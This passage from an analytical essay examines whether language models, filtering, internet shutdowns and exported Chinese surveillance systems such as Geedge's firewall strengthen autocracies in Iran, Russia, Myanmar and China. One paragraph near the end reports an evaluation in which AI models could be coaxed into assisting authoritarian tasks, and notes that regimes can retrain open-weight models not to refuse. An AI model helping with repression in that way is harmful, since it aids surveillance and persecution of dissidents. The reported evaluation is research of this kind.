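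The second shutdown began in late February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted about 88 days. It is the longest national shutdown that Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) has recorded. The two shutdowns together kept most Iranians offline for about 108 of the year's first 151 days.

Some people kept access. By May, providers were selling packages called "Internet Pro", according to VPNLab.io's *Freedom on the Net 2026*. CNTI's *Internet Shutdowns, Press Freedom and the Global Information Crisis* reports that hard-line politicians and lawmakers had privileged access while ordinary people paid a great deal to stay connected. This is nearly the reverse of Heo and Zerbini's arrangement, in which opponents see the foreign internet and supporters don't. It makes sense if the regime had stopped trying to win over its opponents and wanted only loyal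 people to tell the world about Iran.

Russia's shutdowns are less drastic because people can still reach a list of approved sites. These include Max, a state-backed messaging app that Freedom House considers full of surveillance features. The VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 Russian regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, according to *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026). Most affected mobile internet and lasted from a few hours to three days. Amnezia sells a way round the blocks, so it has an interest in publicising them.

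*Freedom on the Net* is based on less local research than it used to be. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, explain that after cuts in American funding, Freedom House could no longer work with local researchers in every country. Network measurements also show the dates of Iran's shutdowns, but the scores for individual countries depend on Freedom House's research.

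### What a shutdown costs

Shutdowns need no classifier and almost no labour, but they cost the economy a lot. Estimates of the loss depend mainly on how much output the shutdown stops, which is especially hard to judge in Iran because the war was also stopping output.

In a hypothetical economy that produces $400 billion a year, an internet shutdown that stops 2 percent of output costs about $22 million a day, or $1.9 billion over 88 days. If it stops only 0.5 percent, the 88-day loss is about $480 million. Meduza reports that Russia has budgeted a record 60 billion rubles for traffic filtering over three years, or about $250 million a year at 80 rubles to the dollar. The higher estimate for the shutdown equals more than seven years of that spending.

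Approved lists and paid packages reduce the economic cost of shutdowns by keeping banks and exporters online, and they make shutdowns easier to repeat. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes the January shutdown as part of a planned move towards an internet where the state blocks everything it hasn't approved and treats access to the rest of the world as a privilege.

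### Did filtering fail?

One explanation for the shutdowns is that cheap filtering doesn't work well enough. Another is that it works, but war and revolt changed the regime's aim. The earlier rule for deleting posts helps distinguish these explanations, because the more damage a missed message would do, the smaller the chance of harm needed to justify blocking it.

Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful to a regime and blocking a harmless one costs the regime a cent. In quiet times, letting a harmful message through costs it $1, so it should block only messages with more than about a 1 percent chance of being harmful. During a revolt, the same message might bring people into the streets and cost $100, which lowers the threshold to 0.01 percent.

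In this example, a shutdown makes sense only during a revolt, and only if the filter is poor. A filter that misses 1 percent of harmful messages leaves about one in 100,000 among those it lets through. That is below even the lower threshold, so the regime can keep the network running during a revolt. A filter that misses half leaves about one in 2,000, or 0.05 percent, which the regime can tolerate in quiet times but not in a revolt.

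Iran's experience fits this combination. Amjadi (2026) reports in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* that both shutdowns started when the stakes suddenly rose, and that by June the state was gradually restoring access. It then went back to heavy filtering. Habibinia (2026) reports in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* that users had slower connections and great difficulty reaching Instagram and TikTok, even with VPNs. The government probably found filtering useful, since it returned to it, but not sufficient in a crisis, since it accepted months of economic damage from the shutdowns.

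Russia is harder to interpret because it is both cutting connections and spending more on filtering. Officials have usually presented mobile shutdowns as a defence against Ukrainian drones, which filtering political content could not provide. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) documents a sharp rise in both disruptions and blocking since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and attributes it partly to the state's longer effort to centralise control of the network. The two methods therefore seem to complement each other, and a shutdown isn't proof that the filters have failed.

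Language models could make shutdowns less necessary by improving the filters, but only where the state can read what people write. They don't help it read encrypted messages on a foreign app. Cutting off foreign apps while keeping Max online pushes people towards a service whose messages the state may be able to read. Language models may therefore matter more after a shutdown than during one, once people have moved to a platform the state can search.

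## Which autocracies gain, and does it keep them in power?

How much a regime gains from language models depends on what limited it before. The models mainly save money for a state that already had enough censors, police and engineers, but they let a state that never had them do things it couldn't do before.

Jennifer Pan points out in Truex's interview that China had cameras everywhere long before generative AI and already used low-tech methods to stop people before they could act. She says AI might make this work more efficient for China, while poorer governments might be able to afford mass surveillance for the first time. But those governments may not control the technology, since Beijing could restrict Chinese models to domestic use and American companies could cut off access to theirs.

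Suppose reading everything that citizens post takes 20,000 censors, each earning $5,000 a year. A rich regime employs all of them for $100 million a year, while a poor one can afford only 1,000 and reads 5 percent of the posts. If software lets 1,000 censors cover every post, the rich regime saves $95 million a year but reads no more than before, while the poor regime spends the same amount and can now read everything.

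Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps countries that are becoming autocracies more than it helps established ones, because the newer autocracies can buy ready-made surveillance systems that China took decades to develop. They name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the countries whose governments are interested in these systems. But they point out that control in China rests on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. No supplier can provide those, so a buyer gets only part of what China has.

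### The Geedge files

The best evidence on what governments buy comes from the leaked files of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall. Wu reports in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and a partner laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences became public in September 2025. A single archive of software packages accounts for 500 gigabytes. The research group InterSecLab analysed more than 100,000 Geedge documents and found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify.

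Geedge sold these governments equipment and software for inspecting internet traffic, not language models. The table draws on *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) and *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), by the activist group Justice For Myanmar.

| Product | What it does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tiangou Secure Gateway | Inspects, records and blocks traffic at internet providers | Set the rules |
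| Cyber Narrator | Searches the records for VPN users and the servers they connect to | Run searches and act on the results |
| AppSketch Works | Manages lists of VPNs to block or allow | Choose what goes on the lists |
| Network Zodiac | Monitors and maintains the system | Repair faults |

The Chinese government also uses the gateway. Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* reports that the gateway is one of the Great Firewall's three known traffic-filtering systems.

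Myanmar's military, which seized power in February 2021, is Geedge's best-documented customer. Geedge's technicians surveyed the country's network in 2022, trained government staff and ran a pilot from June to November. The documents suggest the system later operated in 26 data centres belonging to 13 providers, with command centres in Yangon and Naypyidaw. It can trace traffic to individual users and locate their phones in real time. Geedge also gave the government a list of 55 priority apps to block, including the messaging app Signal. One provider, Frontiir, denies having the equipment, but Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab consider the denial false.

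The system still needs a lot of human work. According to Law's summary of InterSecLab's findings, AI looks for unusual patterns and scores users' behaviour, then analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do. Local staff choose what to block, while Geedge updates the core software from China. Myanmar's agreement included three years of monthly updates and visiting technicians. After that, the ministry was expected to buy a support package that put two Geedge engineers on site. When the system disrupted the mobile operator Mytel's network in April 2024, Mytel's technicians failed to fix it and had to meet government staff.

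A customer therefore doesn't have to design a national firewall, but still needs people to run it. According to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025), Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar all gained technology they previously lacked, which fits Pan's argument. But Tong and Cai found little about prices in the leak, and no direct evidence that governments had used the equipment to target activists, so the files are much better evidence of what these governments can do than of what they have achieved or saved.

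### What happens when a supplier leaves

The Canadian company Sandvine, which had provided technology for Pakistan's national firewall, left in 2023 amid growing scrutiny. The Globe and Mail reports that Geedge quickly took its place and apparently reused equipment that Sandvine had installed. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the country's surveillance and censorship technology to firms in Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates, China, Canada and the United States.

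Losing a supplier does little harm to a regime that can find another, so the risk Pan describes is greatest where only a few companies can do the work. Geedge's shared list of servers used by VPNs and other circumvention tools could be hard for its customers to replace. The company collects the servers' addresses from all its installations, so a server discovered in one country can be blocked in the others almost immediately. This gives a poor government the benefit of searches it could never afford to run itself.

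If that government lost access to the updates, its list would gradually stop working. If VPN companies replaced a tenth of their servers each month, the list would cover only 28 percent of them after a year. Governments that share a supplier are also exposed to the same leaks. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) note in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* that their findings can help developers of circumvention tools, who could use them against the same gateway in several countries.

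Language models are harder to take away than firewall support because many Chinese models are open-weight. Pan's warning applies more to models that a regime can reach only through a company's servers. An old model would also remain more useful than an old list of addresses, because officials can describe new events in its instructions.

### Has the total bill fallen?

Law's figure of $198.5 billion for China's public security spending in 2019 comes from Taiwan's Institute for National Defence and Security Research. That is 1,331.7 billion yuan, 12 percent more than the official military budget. The figure predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether language models have reduced this spending.

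Screening posts costs so little by comparison that any large saving would have to come from police and other security staff.

Law regards savings from AI as unproven. He expects the continuing need for human oversight to keep costs high, and he expects those costs to become harder to afford as China's economy slows. He hopes this will create openings for dissent, especially during unrest, when censors have more to do.

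High spending doesn't necessarily mean that AI has failed, however. Suppose monitoring one person costs $1,000 a year and a regime monitors a million people. If AI cuts the cost to $250 and the regime decides to monitor five million, it watches five times as many people while its spending rises by a quarter, from $1 billion to $1.25 billion. A fall in unrest would therefore be a better measure of what the regime has gained than total spending.

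### Facial recognition and unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) did this for facial recognition in China. Their paper shares the title *AI-tocracy* with Cao, Li and Yue's study of automated censorship. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. They picked out the contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

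The first test was whether unrest led local governments to buy more of the technology. About 18 more incidents of unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) led to roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter. That is a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases for a rise of one standard deviation in unrest.

Growing cities might have had both more unrest and more money for technology, so the researchers also used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest that day, but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. The researchers counted only the unrest that could be predicted from local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

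Next they tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Because the places with the most unrest bought the most facial recognition, they compared how strongly unrest responded to weather that usually encourages it. Where a prefecture's police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more cameras, the effect was more than halved. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals. This makes it less likely that better-run local governments explain the results.

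This is the strongest available evidence that AI helps an autocracy keep order, but the basic estimate for facial recognition alone is only borderline significant. It is stronger when the researchers control for local population. In average weather, prefectures that had bought more of both facial recognition and cameras had more unrest, perhaps because unrest had led them to buy the equipment. The study therefore shows that the technology weakened one trigger of unrest, but not that it reduced unrest overall. The data also end before the November 2022 protests against China's lockdowns.

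The study also doesn't show that AI keeps a regime in power, because China's regime survived the whole period and most local protests don't threaten it. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

They also found that repression at home helped Chinese companies sell abroad. After receiving its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 percent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Poorer regimes can therefore buy products that China's spending on its own security helped to develop.

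### From faces to text

These results may not apply to language models. Facial recognition can give police a person's name and location, but a language model that flags an angry post gives them only the post, unless the platform also hands over the author's identity.

Only the state has the data to use facial recognition on a large scale. One contract with police in China's Heilongjiang province covered at least 30 million people. Protesters have no similar database of plain-clothes officers, but they can use many of the same language models as the government. Facial recognition should therefore help the regime more than language models do.

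People can also change what they write more easily than they can change their faces. Under repression, they learn to hide their opinions, but a camera can record someone who says nothing. They can still cover their faces, though. On a recent visit to China, Pan noticed that most women were wearing sun masks that left only their eyes and mouths visible. She thinks they wore them mainly out of vanity, but the masks also hide them from cameras.

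A language model could still add to the effect of facial recognition by reading the messages of everyone cameras recorded near a protest and summarising their contacts for the police. In Beraja and colleagues' study, facial recognition worked better with more cameras, so language models may also work best as part of a larger system, and a rich state is more likely to have the other parts.

### Does a dictator still need willing people?

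Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will remove a limit on repression. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Truex quotes, he argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. A regime that used powerful AI instead of people would not face this limit and could be extremely difficult to reform or overthrow.

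Roberts agrees with part of this. Before AI, she says, governments struggled to recruit, train and monitor enough people to carry out surveillance. Those people also had aims of their own, a principal-agent problem that machines could reduce. But she expects people to find ways around the new surveillance and the state to respond by watching them more closely, which may eventually provoke a backlash.

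Pan's research suggests that finding willing people was not the main obstacle to repression in China, where officials accepted even mass internment to avoid missing a threat. Replacing such officials with machines would make repression cheaper but remove little restraint. Amodei's argument is stronger where officials are reluctant or disloyal.

It also matters which people AI replaces. A language model can replace people who read posts, but not soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new hires were desk officers. The police therefore needed fewer people on patrol, but still needed officers to interpret the results and others to make arrests. Amodei's argument would be much stronger if machines could do those jobs too.

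Having fewer employees makes leaks less likely. If each of 300 employees has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking documents in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 78 percent. With 30 employees, it falls to 14 percent. But each of the 30 probably has access to more documents, and some may work for a foreign supplier, where a single leak can expose the systems of several governments, as the Geedge leak did.

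AI models may refuse orders too, but their refusals are a weak safeguard. Truex describes Andy Hall's Dictatorship Eval, a test in which models could eventually be coaxed into helping with authoritarian tasks. A regime that runs an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse. On this point the evidence supports Amodei, since a government can't retrain a reluctant police officer so easily.

### Would spin dictators turn to fear?

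In Guriev and Treisman's model, a ruler prefers persuasion and censorship to force partly because force is expensive. Language models make persuasion and censorship cheaper, which should help a spin dictator keep relying on them. Facial recognition makes force cheaper, which should encourage rulers to shift towards rule by fear. A regime that buys both technologies could keep relying on spin or shift towards fear.

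Cheaper surveillance could instead make repression less visible. Suppose a regime wants to stop 100 protest organisers. If only one in 20 of its suspects is an organiser, it has to detain 2,000 people to catch them all, which the public will notice. If better surveillance raises that share to half, it has to detain only 200, and can charge them one at a time with tax fraud. Pan says technology already allows governments to target repression more precisely and less visibly. Spin dictators could therefore repress more of their real opponents while most people noticed less violence.

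Recent turns to rule by fear had other causes. Russia made the change after it failed to win quickly in Ukraine, and Myanmar's military seized power more than a year before the pilot of Geedge's firewall began. Between 2022 and 2024, the group Data for Myanmar counted nearly 1,500 arrests over anti-military posts on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram. The military was clearly willing to rule by fear before it had the firewall, though the firewall may help it find more people to arrest.

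The wider decline in freedom also began long before language models. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that global freedom declined in 2025 for the 20th consecutive year, worsening in 54 countries and improving in 35. It attributes the decline to coups, armed conflicts, elected leaders who attack democratic institutions, and harsher repression by existing autocracies. Since 2005, 19 countries have fallen from its "Partly Free" category to "Not Free". Their governments may gain the most from buying a ready-made system.

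Surveillance could make it much easier for a ruler to turn to fear later, even if it doesn't cause that turn. Roberts points out that many people in China support facial recognition because they think it reduces crime, and that a government can easily extend a system built to fight crime to cover political activity. A spin dictator could install cameras with public approval and use them mainly against thieves for years. If the economy then collapsed and people stopped believing the news, the ruler would already have the means to find and arrest protesters.
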